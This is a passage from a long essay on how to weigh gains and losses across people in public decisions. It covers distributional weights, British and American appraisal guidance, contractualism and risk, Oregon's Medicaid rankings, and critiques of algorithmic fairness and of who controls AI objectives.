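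If income in A is the reference, A's weight is 1 and B's is (1/3)^1.4, or about 0.215. B's loss of £3,900 then counts as about £838, while A's gain still counts as £2,700, so the move to A now passes. The weighted choice gives up £1,200 of willingness to pay, because people in B lose £3,900 of benefit and people in A gain only £2,700.

Batley (2026), in *Distribution Incidence Research*, a study for the UK transport department, shows where the formula comes from. If W is social welfare, Uᵢ is person i's wellbeing and Yᵢ is that person's income, then the effect of a policy that makes small changes to incomes is

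dW = Σ (∂W/∂Uᵢ) × (dUᵢ/dYᵢ) × dYᵢ

The first term is how much society values an extra unit of the person's wellbeing, the second is the extra wellbeing the person gets from a pound, and the third is the person's gain or loss in pounds. The weight is the product of the first two terms. Analysts usually set the first term to 1 for everybody and assume the second equals Y^(−μ). Dividing by the value at the reference income then gives the formula above.

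Distributional weights can be justified without any special concern for the poor. A utilitarian who counts everyone's wellbeing equally would use them too, because money does more for people who have less of it.

The size of the gain depends partly on whose income is used as the reference, but the better site is the same either way. With A as the reference, moving the ambulance to A produces a net gain of about £1,862. With B as the reference, B's weight is 1, A's is about 4.66, and the same move produces a net gain of about £8,670. Batley concludes that weighted totals are suitable for ranking projects, but warns against comparing them with unweighted totals as if both were in ordinary pounds.

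### From the sum to the worst-off person

Someone who cares about more than the total can change how much society counts each person's wellbeing. Under the priority view, which philosophers call prioritarianism, a gain in wellbeing matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, even after the analyst has allowed for how much more a pound does for the poor. A stricter rule, maximin, looks only at the worst-off person. Economists join these rules into one adjustable family, named after Anthony Atkinson:

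W = Σ uᵢ^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ), or Σ log uᵢ when γ = 1

Here each u is a person's wellbeing, measured on a scale where every score is positive. When γ is 0, the formula is the plain sum. Raising γ gives more priority to the worse off, and as γ grows without limit the ranking approaches maximin. The formula looks like the one economists use to convert income into wellbeing, where μ describes how income affects wellbeing and data can help to estimate it. But γ is the weight given to inequality in wellbeing itself, which no survey of incomes could settle.

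To illustrate the family, we can ignore incomes and assume that each caller's wellbeing is 30 points minus the minutes they wait. If the ambulance is near A, callers in A have 25 points and callers in B have 5. If it is midway between A and B, callers in A have 22 points and callers in B have 18.

| Rule | Near A | Midway | Better site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (γ = 0) | 23,000 | 21,600 | Near A |
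| Mild priority (γ = 0.5, sum of square roots) | 4,724 | 4,646 | Near A |
| Stronger priority (γ = 1, sum of logarithms) | 3,058 | 3,071 | Midway |
| Worst-off caller | 5 | 18 | Midway |

The preferred location for the ambulance changes when γ reaches about 0.88. Below that value, a planner who gives some priority to the worse off would still put it near A.

In this table, priority helps B because callers there wait longest, whereas the income weights helped A because people there are poorer. If B is both rich and remote, "the worse off" could mean either district, and we must combine money and waiting into one measure of wellbeing before a social welfare function can rank them. A service that uses only income weights in effect treats a rich person's long wait as a smaller problem than a poor person's short one.

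Maximising total wellbeing can give a very different result from maximising willingness to pay, even when no one's wellbeing gets extra weight. Liscow imagines two towns of equal size that differ only in income, with $9 a head in Richtown and $1 in Poortown. A government has ten units of clean air to divide between them, and clean air improves everyone's wellbeing equally. Liscow calculates that maximising willingness to pay gives all ten units to Richtown, while maximising total wellbeing divides them equally if the towns can't trade. People who did not know which town they would live in would give up 45% of their income to have the equal division.

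### Weights in American and British guidance

American regulators had an official elasticity for a little over a year. Federal agencies estimate the costs and benefits of regulations under a document called Circular A-4, which the president's budget office issued in 2003 and revised in November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025), the revised version recommended an elasticity of 1.4, which the office took from a survey of the research. Agencies could decide whether to use weights, and could choose another elasticity if it suited a particular regulation better. They could present the weighted result as their main estimate, unless it was less informative about welfare. But they always had to publish the ordinary estimate as well, which the circular described as "traditionally weighted".

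The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192*, signed on 31 January 2025, required the budget office to revoke the revised circular and reinstate the 2003 version, which it did in February. The order sets out a general programme of deregulation, under which agencies must identify ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one, and contains no argument about weights.

In Britain, official support for weights has lasted longer. Batley traces it to the 2003 edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging public spending. That edition stated that analysts should in principle weight each cost and benefit by the prosperity of the people affected. It put the elasticity between 0.7 and 1.5, and treated 1 as defensible. The 2022 edition raised the estimate to 1.3, and *The Green Book (2026)* keeps that figure. Under the current formula, analysts divide the national median household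 income by the median income of the group affected, after adjusting both for household size, and raise the result to the power 1.3. A gain of £1,000 therefore counts as about £2,460 if it goes to households on half the median income, and about £410 if it goes to households on twice the median.

The guidance permits weights but does not require them for every project. If a proposal has highly significant distributional effects, or if redistribution is one of its aims, analysts should estimate how it affects each group's welfare. When they use weights, they must also show the unweighted figures.

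The formula is hard to apply. Batley's study, which the Department for Transport released in May 2026 as *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal*, reviews a method that the department itself developed. Batley finds the case for weights persuasive but reports that official bodies rarely use them anywhere in the world, and never in transport. Few British transport models separate travellers by income, and the available income data are too coarse for the detail that most models need.

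The department tries to get round this by weighting types of journey according to their purpose, distance and mode of transport. Batley prefers weights for income groups. Rich and poor people often make the same type of journey, so an average for all of them hides the differences that the weights are meant to capture. Weighting by journey type would also leave the department unable to report how much of a project's benefit went to each income group.

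Weighting is also difficult because the person who saves the time may not keep the benefit. Suppose a new bus route saves £1 million worth of time for tenants on half the median income. With the Green Book's weight, this counts as about £2.46 million. If the route makes the area more attractive and landlords on twice the median income take 60% of the benefit through higher rents, the weighted value falls to about £1.23 million. The unweighted total is £1 million in both cases, so analysts who don't use weights have never needed to know who ends up with the benefit. Batley looked for evidence on how transport benefits pass into rents, wages and prices, and could not find enough even for rules of thumb.

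### Why an hour of leisure has one price

British transport appraisal has nevertheless allowed for distribution in a simpler way for decades. Faster journeys often make up a large part of a project's benefits, so the price analysts put on an hour saved matters a great deal. Richer travellers will generally pay more to save an hour. If planners used each group's own price, a road through a rich area would look better than an identical road through a poor one. Instead, the Department for Transport values non-work travel time, including commuting and leisure, at standard rates that don't vary with income.

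Batley gives two reasons for this. The first is that measuring what travellers would pay on every new scheme would be slow and expensive. The second is a policy decision that society does not want to value a better-off person's time saving more highly than a poorer person's. The department also uses a standard value for preventing a death. It treats travel on an employer's business differently. Research from 2014–15 that informs its guidance valued an hour of business travel at £27.61 by rail and £16.74 by car.

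American practice has been less consistent. Liscow reports that US transport department guidance from 2016 set a higher value of time for air and high-speed rail than for other travel between cities, explicitly because the passengers had higher incomes. Applicants for one large federal grant programme had to use these values, so an airport had an advantage over a bus station that saved its passengers the same number of hours.

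A standard value is equivalent to a distributional weight in the special case where the elasticity is 1 and willingness to pay for time rises in proportion to income. The ambulance example meets the second condition, since B's residents earn three times as much as A's and would pay three times as much. With an elasticity of 1, B's weight is one third, so each of its £3 minutes counts as £1, the same as a minute in A. With an elasticity of 1.4, a minute in B counts as only 64p.

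That last figure is suspicious. If a minute of waiting does everyone the same harm, and an extra pound is worth only 0.215 times as much to people in B, they should be willing to pay about £4.66 a minute. They would pay only £3, so either 1.4 is too high for these people or they suffer less from waiting. The second explanation is plausible for a delayed train but hard to believe for a cardiac arrest. A service that values every patient's minute equally would do better to count the minutes directly, as the standard value does, and apply the weights only to gains and losses of money.

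A standard value can also harm the people it is meant to help if they have to pay for the improvement. Suppose a bus company values everyone's time at £2 a minute and charges poor passengers £1.50 for each minute a new service saves them. The project looks worthwhile, but passengers who value a minute at £1 would rather have kept the slower bus and the money. The argument for a standard value is therefore strongest when somebody else pays, as with most roads and ambulances, which are funded by general taxation.

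### Whether the weights are arbitrary

Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, supports studying who gains and who loses from a regulation but is sceptical of weights. Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, objects that a weighted total mixes efficiency and fairness, so readers can't tell whether a regulation passed because its benefits were large or because modest benefits went to people whose gains were weighted heavily. Cordes also thinks the theory behind the weights is weak, because even if a dollar matters less to a person who becomes richer, this doesn't prove that it matters less to that person than to someone poorer. Cordes would have analysts report efficiency and distribution separately and leave the weighing to politicians.

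The usual reply is that an unweighted sum has weights too. Batley shows algebraically that the unweighted total measures social welfare only if society counts each person's wellbeing in inverse proportion to how much an extra pound adds to it. If a pound does 0.215 times as much for someone in B as for someone in A, then adding up pounds equally means counting a unit of wellbeing in B about 4.66 times as heavily as a unit in A. Few people would defend that ratio if they saw it written down. The 2023 circular likewise describes the unweighted sum as "traditionally weighted".

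Cordes could answer that the unweighted total is meant to measure only efficiency, not welfare. That is consistent, but then preferring the larger total needs a separate justification, such as the double distortion argument, which relies on a tax change that an ambulance service can't make.

The reply does not show that either 1.3 or 1.4 is the right elasticity. How much this matters depends on the decision. In the ambulance example, the move to A passes with any elasticity above about 0.33, which includes the American figure and every value in the 2003 Green Book's range. An official would be wrong to reject the move because the elasticity was uncertain. But if people in B valued their loss at £10,000 instead of £3,900, the move would pass only with an elasticity above about 1.19. The ambulance would stay midway with the elasticity that Britain considered defensible in 2003 and move to A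 with the one it uses now. In a case like that, the decision-maker should say openly that the result depends on the choice of elasticity.

Publishing both totals, as the Green Book requires, answers much of Cordes's objection, because a minister can see what the weights have changed and overrule them. Publishing both helps less when a computer program chooses the site, because the program needs a single score to compare the options. If it adds up willingness to pay and nobody enters any weights, everyone gets a weight of 1.

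## The case for limits that no total gain can override

Weights change how many small gains it takes to outweigh one large loss, but enough small gains will still outweigh it. Under the stronger priority rule from the last section (γ = 1), the ambulance belongs midway when district A makes 900 calls. If A's calls rise above about 1,002, the ambulance belongs back in A under the same rule, and callers in B wait 25 minutes although nothing in B has changed. Some philosophers think that no number of people saving 3 minutes each could justify that wait.

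### Separate persons and side constraints

John Rawls traced the problem to a false analogy in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A sensible person puts up with the dentist to avoid worse pain later, and *The Separateness of Persons Objection* explains that utilitarians trade harms to some people against benefits to others in much the same way. Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". The dentist's patient later benefits from the treatment, but a caller in B gets nothing from the minutes saved in A.

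The utilitarian R. M. Hare, quoted in *Sacrifice and Separate Persons* (2005), replied that equal concern for people means giving equal weight to their interests, as a prudent person does with their own present and future. That answers the charge that utilitarians overlook anyone, but it doesn't explain why a gain to one person should make up for a loss to another, which was Rawls's point. According to *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons*, giving priority to the worse off fails in very similar ways.

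Robert Nozick drew a stricter conclusion in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people's rights are side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of minimising rights violations. If officials could stop a murderous riot by punishing an innocent man, punishing him might minimise violations. A side constraint forbids it anyway, because the officials themselves would be violating his rights.

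Nozick's constraints mostly forbid people to harm others or take their property. They give B's callers no claim to a quick ambulance, and Nozick objected to taxing some people to meet the needs of others. To protect B, we need a theory that also covers failures to help.

### Comparing complaints one at a time

T. M. Scanlon made a case for such limits, which no total gain can override, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that people may object only on their own behalf, and must withdraw the objection if every alternative would burden someone else more. In the simplest version, the decision-maker compares the strongest individual complaint against each option and picks the option for which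 that complaint is weakest.

If only minutes matter, each caller in B can complain that the site near A adds 13 minutes to their wait, and each caller in A can complain that the midway site adds 3 minutes to theirs. Each B caller's complaint is larger, so the ambulance goes midway whether A makes 900 calls or 9 million.

In Scanlon's best-known example, a man called Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for 15 minutes, during a World Cup match that will last another hour. If Jones's pain counts as 100,000 units and each viewer's annoyance as one, a planner who adds them up will leave him there once more than 100,000 people are watching. Scanlon thought the rescuers should free him at once, however many viewers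 there were, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

This test can conflict with helping the worst-off person. In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a woman called Blue and a million other people will die at 30 unless we intervene. We can let Blue live to 70, or let everyone, including Blue, live to 35. Blue would lose 35 years under the second plan, while each of the others would lose only 5 under the first, so the simple complaint test favours Blue. Maximin, the rule of making the worst-off person as well off as possible, favours the second plan, as would almost anyone using common sense.

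### From a protected claim to a constraint

A designer who accepts such limits has to treat protected claims as constraints, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any finite penalty for breaking them. If the ambulance service adds 100 minutes to every wait over 15 minutes, the site near A still scores better once A makes more than about 3,770 calls. A bigger penalty only raises that number. A constraint that nobody may wait more than 15 minutes rules out the site near A however many calls A makes.

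But constraints can conflict. Suppose the service can park its ambulance anywhere on the road between the two sites, and waits change evenly along it. If it promises B a wait of at most 15 minutes and A a wait of at most 7, no parking place satisfies both. Software can detect the conflict, but somebody then has to buy another ambulance or break a promise. The philosopher Thomas Nagel raised a similar worry about contractualism. He suggested that in the present state of the world there may be no principles that everyone has to accept, because any rule about aid will either require too much of the rich or do too little for the destitute.

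A more familiar weakness is that an optimiser tends to do no more than a constraint requires, like a property developer who includes the minimum number of rent-stabilised flats. On the road between the two sites, the mean wait grows with distance from A, so the best permitted place is the one closest to A. Callers in B wait exactly 15 minutes there, and callers in A wait about 7.3. When the service had only two sites to choose from, the same promise gave B a wait of 12 minutes. The extra choice of sites has made B worse off because the service can now make callers there wait as long as the promise allows.

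Planning for exactly 15 minutes also leaves no room for error. If traffic makes half the journeys slower than expected, half of B's callers will wait longer than the service promised.

Laufer and colleagues compare a constraint to a diet that forbids added sugar. Nobody can tell from the rule alone whether the dieter wants to lose weight or to protest against the sugar industry. The ambulance service can do better by adding a second step that reflects the purpose of the limit. For example, it could choose the site with the shortest wait for B from all the permitted sites whose mean wait is within 5% of the best. That moves the ambulance back to the midway site and cuts B's wait to 12 minutes.

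### Oregon's list of treatments

Between 1990 and 1992, Oregon met strong objections to a formula that had no such limits. The state wanted to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to everyone below the federal poverty line, and to fund this by no longer covering some treatments. A state commission paired each medical condition with a treatment, ranked the pairs, and left the legislature to decide how far down the list to fund.

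Coffman (2007), in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, describes how the commission first ranked the pairs by cost and usefulness. In simplified form, the formula was

score = cost ÷ (years of benefit × gain in quality of life)

The gain was the difference between a patient's expected quality of life with and without treatment, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. The commission based its values for different states of health partly on a telephone survey of Oregonians. Treatments with lower scores ranked higher. Hadorn notes in *Oregon priority setting process* that dividing cost by expected benefit is the standard rule in cost-effectiveness theory, because it produces the most health for a given budget.

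The draft list of 1990 put capping a tooth one place above surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill. According to figures Hadorn published in 1991, capping a tooth cost about $38 and brought a gain of 0.08 for 4 years, or 0.32 units of benefit. The surgery cost $4,015 and brought a gain of 0.71 for 48 years, or about 34 units. The two ranked so closely because each cost a little under $120 per unit. For the price of one operation, the state could cap about 105 teeth and produce almost the same total benefit. Splints for painful jaw joints also ranked just above surgery for appendicitis.

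Better data might have changed the ranking of some of these treatments, but under the formula, enough small benefits could still outweigh a life. After an outcry, the commission grouped treatments into broad categories. It ranked first the treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery, followed by maternity care and then treatments that prevent death without full recovery. The commissioners then moved individual treatments by hand.

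The federal government rejected this revised list in August 1992. Health secretary Louis Sullivan, quoted in *Oregon letter from 62 orgs* (2022), wrote that the plan in substantial part valued disabled people's lives less than other people's, and that this was inconsistent with the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. His department objected to the survey and to adjustments based on "quality of life" and "ability to function". If two treatments each extend a life by 20 years, but one patient recovers fully and the other needs a wheelchair and has a score of 0.7, the first treatment produces 20 units and the second 14. The disability then gives the second patient a weaker claim to be kept alive.

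Sullivan required the plan to treat people equally, whatever its total benefit. *The "Oregon Plan" and the ADA*, a law review article, proposed that courts instead balance the state's health act against the disability law, which would have made discrimination one more harm to weigh.

Enforcing the limit also had a downside. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that the plan was unambiguously good for about 120,000 people who would gain insurance, but that its net effect on existing patients was unclear. People without insurance can have very strong complaints too, so the complaint test doesn't obviously favour the rejection. In the end, the rejection mostly delayed the plan. The federal government approved an amended version in March 1993, and the Los Angeles Times, in *Oregon Wins OK to Ration Medical Care*, reported that it would still cover the extra 120,000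 people. The amended plan paid for everything down to line 568 and excluded the 120 treatments below.

People still argue over quality-adjusted life years, which multiply years of life by a quality score, much as Oregon did. Congress restricted their use in Medicare in 2010. The National Council on Disability's *NCD Letter to Center for Medicaid and CHIP Services* (2022), on the renewal of Oregon's plan, cites the 1992 rejection. It also disputes a claim by researchers at Tufts Medical Center that the measure helps disabled people. The researchers have a point, since a measure that counted only years of life would count no benefit from restoring movement or relieving pain. But an agency could use quality scores to compare such treatments without using them to decide whose life to save.

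### When everyone would rather break the limit

*Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2001) proves that a rule that gives weight to anything besides people's wellbeing can favour a plan that leaves everyone worse off. Suppose a rule ranks plan X above plan Y even though everyone is equally well off under both. If plan Y is then changed to give everyone a little more money, everyone is better off under Y. But if the rule doesn't react sharply to tiny changes, it will still rank X higher when the amount is small enough.

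A fixed limit can have this effect even when the amounts are large. If a minute is worth £1 to every caller, the service could station the ambulance near A and have A's callers pay each caller in B £20. Each caller in B would get £20 for a loss worth £13, and A's callers would together pay £2,000 for a gain worth £2,700. Everyone would prefer this to the midway site, but the 15-minute limit forbids it.

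One solution is to let people waive the limit. Scanlon's theory allows this more easily than a fixed rule does, because B's callers have little reason to reject an arrangement they all prefer. But all of them have to prefer it, and someone with a heart condition may refuse £20. Another solution is to set the limit on overall wellbeing instead of waiting time. Such a floor never blocks a change that makes everyone better off, since anyone above the floor stays above it. But the service would have to measure each person's overall wellbeing, which is much harder than timing an ambulance.

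Some contractualists would accept the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lawn that will survive if at least 90% of people keep off it. A rule that lets only a privileged racial minority walk on the grass makes those people better off than a total ban does, and nobody else loses a walk. The others could still reasonably reject the rule as an insult. Kaplow and Shavell could answer that an insult lowers wellbeing, so the rule isn't a Pareto improvement. The two sides then disagree only about a case in which nobody minds the rule, and there it is much less clear that the rule should be forbidden. The proof is a good reason to let people waive limits that exist for their own benefit, but a weak reason to abandon limits that protect people who haven't agreed to the loss.

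### Whether the numbers count

A more serious difficulty arises when people on both sides face the same loss. In a case based on a 1977 article by John Taurek, five swimmers are stranded on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock before the tide covers them both. Each swimmer has the same complaint about being left to drown, so comparing complaints one at a time produces a tie. The lifeguard might as well toss a coin, which gives everyone a 50% chance of rescue. But most people think the lifeguard should save the five.

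Scanlon originally answered that the lone swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, so the other four break the tie. Michael Otsuka objected that this doesn't give any one of the five a stronger complaint than the lone swimmer's. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) accepts the criticism and says it was a mistake to compare each complaint with only the strongest one on the other side.

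In his new argument, one of the five objects to a rule that would let the lifeguard save the lone swimmer. We then weigh her objection against the effects on other people of granting it. The lone swimmer would die, but the other four on the objector's rock would live, and saving any one of them balances that death. Her objection succeeds because nothing is left to outweigh her own reason to want to live. Each of the five can make the same argument. The other four reduce the net harm to others of granting her objection without making the objection itself stronger.

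The argument works only for equal losses. Parfit asks us to choose between one person suffering agony for 100 years and a million people suffering it for 100 years minus a day. The first person has the strongest single complaint, but it is hard to believe that sparing one person a single extra day is worth a million lifetimes of agony. Scanlon agrees that many lesser harms may sometimes balance a greater one, but has no general account of how many lesser harms are needed.

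He has also changed his explanation of the transmitter room. Viewers' enjoyment can count when the station schedules routine maintenance, and a thoughtful station would choose an hour when few people are watching. But it doesn't count against freeing Jones, because a stranger's brief enjoyment is not relevant to a decision about someone's agony. Whether a benefit is relevant is a moral question that depends on the decision and on how the people involved are related.

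This is a large concession, because the theory now forbids adding up gains only when they are too trivial to bear on the decision. A designer who follows it would first decide which benefits count against a serious loss, then compare the totals of those that do. I would rather wait 3 minutes longer for treatment of a sprained ankle than have someone else wait 13 minutes with a heart attack, but if callers in both districts may be dying, district A's 3 minutes can't be left out.

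### Prospects in advance and outcomes afterwards

Most decisions of this kind change people's risks, and nobody knows at the time who will die. Supporters of the larger total can therefore also reply that a policy may be justified to everyone, including those it ends up harming, if it improved each person's prospects in advance. Johann Frick develops this argument in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015). Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines.

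| Vaccine | Result | Strongest complaint in advance | Strongest complaint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child lives, with one paralysed leg | Certain paralysis of a leg | Paralysis of a leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | 0.1% risk of death | Death |
| 3 | 999,000 children recover fully and 1,000 identified children die | Certain death | Death |

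Someone who compares outcomes will choose vaccine 1, because vaccine 2 is almost certain to kill at least one child. Frick chooses vaccine 2. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, one child, Ann, can expect 8 from vaccine 1 and 9.99 from vaccine 2. Anyone who cared only about Ann would give her vaccine 2, and the same reasoning applies to every other child. But Frick rejects vaccine 3, because it offers nothing to the 1,000 children whose names we know. Scanlon, who once judged policies by their outcomes, has since moved towards Frick's view.

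The ambulance case shows why it matters whether people share the same prospects. Suppose each extra minute of waiting adds 0.1 percentage points to a caller's risk of death. The midway site would then lead to about 2.7 extra deaths in A, and the site near A to about 1.3 in B. Counting deaths afterwards favours the site near A. In advance, however, that site adds 1.3 points to the risk of each caller in B, while the midway site adds only 0.3 points to the risk of each caller in A, so B has the stronger complaint. If everyone moved around and had a 90% chance of falling ill in A, the site near A would be safer for all of them and Frick's argument would support it, but the argument doesn't support that site when the same people always live in B.

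*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* examines routine activities in which some people bear the risk and others get the benefit, so Frick can't divide them into identical gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path, uses nothing that air travel provides, and dies when debris falls on him. Flying never improved his prospects, but a contractualist can reply that he benefits from a general freedom to take small risks. This reply makes the justification much less direct.

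Rüger objects that Frick's view also depends too much on what the decision-maker happens to know. If we lose the records that identify the 1,000 children whom vaccine 3 can't help, every child again has a 99.9% chance of survival. Frick's view then permits the vaccine, although the same children will die. In another of Rüger's cases, a villain holds 26 hostages and will either kill one or injure the other 25, lowering their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If we know who would die, contractualism requires sparing her. If we don't, each hostage's expected wellbeing is about 9.62 with the killing and 9.52 with the injuries, so the killing is preferable on Frick's view.

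Frances Kamm's examples suggest that what we know when we act does matter. Many people would let ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian killed. Far fewer would forbid a driver to brake for a pedestrian in the road, even if braking would delay the ambulance and kill five patients on board. Some contractualists therefore consider both prospects and outcomes, but they have trouble with cases like one from Sophia Reibetanz. A hundred workers are in a field with a hidden mine that will injure one of them. Another person can disarm it, but will certainly catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each worker's 1% risk of injury is only a tenth as bad as the pneumonia, so the person who could disarm the mine has the strongest complaint in advance and may refuse.

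Rüger's objection is the most important one for an organisation that runs an automated system, because such an organisation often chooses how much to find out. A welfare office may know that its software will wrongly accuse 1% of claimants without knowing which ones. Frick allows a decision-maker to act without identifying the victims only when finding out would cost more than anyone could reasonably expect it to spend. An office that could check each case cheaply therefore can't defend the accusations by saying that every claimant had a 99% chance of avoiding one.

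## The case that control over the objective is what matters

Advice to compensate losers, give them extra weight or protect them with a limit is useful only if whoever runs the system wants to follow it. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, therefore ask who gets to choose the objective function, and why. They reach this question by criticising how computer scientists usually define fairness.

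### Three objections to fairness as the absence of bias

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, imagines a company that uses an algorithm to promote the employees who will add most to its profits. The algorithm passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one is likely to have children and the other to care for elderly relatives, which would make them less available outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the system is not biased, since it maximises profit as intended.

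The economist's reasoning fits predictive parity, a common definition of fairness. A hiring system meets it if the people selected from each group have the same average merit, where merit means whatever the decision-maker wants from them. Kasy and Abebe first object that this judges the owner by the owner's own goal. If an employer could predict perfectly who would be productive, hiring for maximum profit would automatically satisfy the definition, however few people from one group got jobs.

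In an example based on theirs, an employer pays each worker £70 a day. A productive worker brings in £100 a day and an unproductive one brings in nothing. There are 100 applicants from an advantaged group, of whom 90 would be productive, and 100 from a disadvantaged group, of whom 80 would be. An employer who knows only each person's group hires everybody, because even the disadvantaged group brings in an average of £80 each. This fails predictive parity, since 90% of the advantaged hires are productive but only 80% of the disadvantaged ones are. If the employer then buys software that identifies every unproductive applicant, hiring meets predictive parity because everyone hired is productive. But 30 people lose their jobs, 20 of them from the disadvantaged group. The employer gains £2,100 a day, which is what those 30 people lose in wages. Unless they find productive work elsewhere, the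 change is purely a transfer from workers to the owner.

Kasy proves that hiring decisions nearly satisfy several fairness definitions if they earn an employer almost as much profit as perfect information would allow. Real employers know less, and one that makes as much profit as its information allows can still violate the definitions, as this employer did before buying the software. So the definitions restrict some profit-seeking employers, but those with the best data are restricted least.

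The second objection is that predictive parity leaves out everything that happens outside the algorithm. Suppose half of each group would be productive, and people in the advantaged group already receive £70 a day from family wealth. Because of a government subsidy, the employer hires everyone in the disadvantaged group and the productive half of the advantaged group. Everybody then has at least £70 a day. If the government ends the subsidy, the employer hires only productive people and the system satisfies predictive parity, but a quarter of the applicants have no income. Narayanan (2025) similarly argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people".

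The third objection is that treating groups equally can increase inequality within them. Suppose the wage is still £70, and the members of one group of 100 would bring in £0, £100, £200 or £300 a day, in equal numbers. In another group of 100, half would bring in £100 and half £200. The employer hires everyone who would bring in at least £100, so hires from the first group bring in £200 on average and hires from the second £150. If a law requires equal averages, the cheapest way to comply is to turn away the 50 people in the second group who would bring in £100. They lose their jobs, the employer loses £1,500 a day and nobody gains. Hiring the 25 people in the first group who would bring in nothing would also equalise the averages, but it would cost the employer £1,750 a day.

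Kasy and Abebe also use data on Compas, a score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They compare the actual scores with two hypothetical alternatives. One lowers every Black defendant's score by a point and raises every white defendant's by a point, and the other predicts reoffending perfectly.

| Scores | Share of flagged defendants who reoffend (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) | Range of the middle half of jail times |
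|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49 / 37 | 24 days |
| Actual | 64% / 60% | 53 / 29 | 25 days |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 66 / 43 | 60 days |

Predictive parity improves from each row to the next. But the racial gap in jail time is about twice as large with the actual scores as with the adjusted ones. Perfect prediction barely reduces that gap and makes jail times much more unequal overall. The jail times are estimates that assume defendants with the same recorded characteristics received higher or lower scores by chance. In *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, a set of slides about the paper, Abebe and Kasy (2021) call this assumption "not credible, but useful for illustration". Many people would prefer perfect prediction despite the inequality, because it would never flag someone who was not going to reoffend.

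### Reading a system's decisions backwards

A planner normally starts with weights on different people's welfare and works out whom to help. Kasy and Abebe instead start with the decisions and ask which weights would make them optimal. If helping someone costs c and is worth b to that person, a planner who gives the person a weight of ω should help whenever ωb is greater than c. Anyone who gets help must therefore have a weight above c/b, and anyone refused must have a weight below it.

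Suppose a lender approves a loan for Maria, who wants a nicer kitchen, and refuses one to Tom, who needs to repair the van he works from.

| | Value to applicant | Cost to lender | Decision | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | £200 | £100 | Approve | Above 0.50 |
| Tom | £400 | £100 | Refuse | Below 0.25 |
| Tom, if likelier to default | £400 | £300 | Refuse | Below 0.75 |

If both loans cost £100, these decisions are optimal only when a pound for Maria counts more than twice as much as a pound for Tom. Nobody at the lender needs to have chosen those weights, since the lender may just hope to sell Maria a mortgage later. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that maximising average accuracy implies weights too. Kasy (2024) suggests in *The Political Economy of AI* that we can think of implied weights as measuring "effective social power", because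 they reveal whose interests the decisions serve.

The answer depends on estimating the costs correctly. If Tom is more likely to default and his loan has an expected cost of £300, a weight of 0.6 for both applicants would explain both decisions. The lender would then be counting each pound of benefit to either applicant as 60p of its own money, which favours itself over both of them but does not favour Maria over Tom.

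An auditor also needs to know how much each person benefits. In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) applied a version of this method to PROGRESA, a large Mexican anti-poverty programme. They used machine learning to estimate how much the programme improved each household's consumption, child health and school attendance, and then looked for the weights that best explained how it ranked households. The programme was more likely to choose indigenous households, but they benefited so much more than others that their implied weight was 11.7% lower. Poorer and larger households had higher weights, and the results were similar to the preferences Mexican residents expressed in a 2021 survey.

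A low weight doesn't prove that anyone intended it. Björkegren and colleagues explain that the method assumes policymakers place no value on outcomes the analyst leaves out, and that the ranking may contain mistakes. PROGRESA's designers probably didn't have such detailed estimates of who would benefit, so the lower weight may reflect poor information more than a lack of political influence.

### Who controls the means of prediction

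*The Means of Prediction* (Kasy, 2025) extends the argument to AI in general. It defines AI as automated decision-making that maximises a measurable reward, so somebody has to choose the reward. A social media feed may promote outrage to win advertising clicks, and a health insurer's algorithm may screen out people likely to become chronically ill. Kasy argues that both systems do what their owners want, so these are not optimisation errors.

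In Kasy's view, whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy needed to build an AI system chooses its objective. Someone with a better objective can't build a rival system without these resources. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) uses scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as its developer uses more resources, to explain why few organisations have enough. In a 2022 estimate from Google DeepMind, the part of the error that comes from limited data is proportional to D^(−0.28), where D is the amount of training data. Halving that part takes about 12 times as much data. The exponent for model size is −0.34, so halving the part that comes from limited size takes a model about 8 times as large. Better algorithms can reduce these requirements, but developing them takes expertise, another of the four resources.

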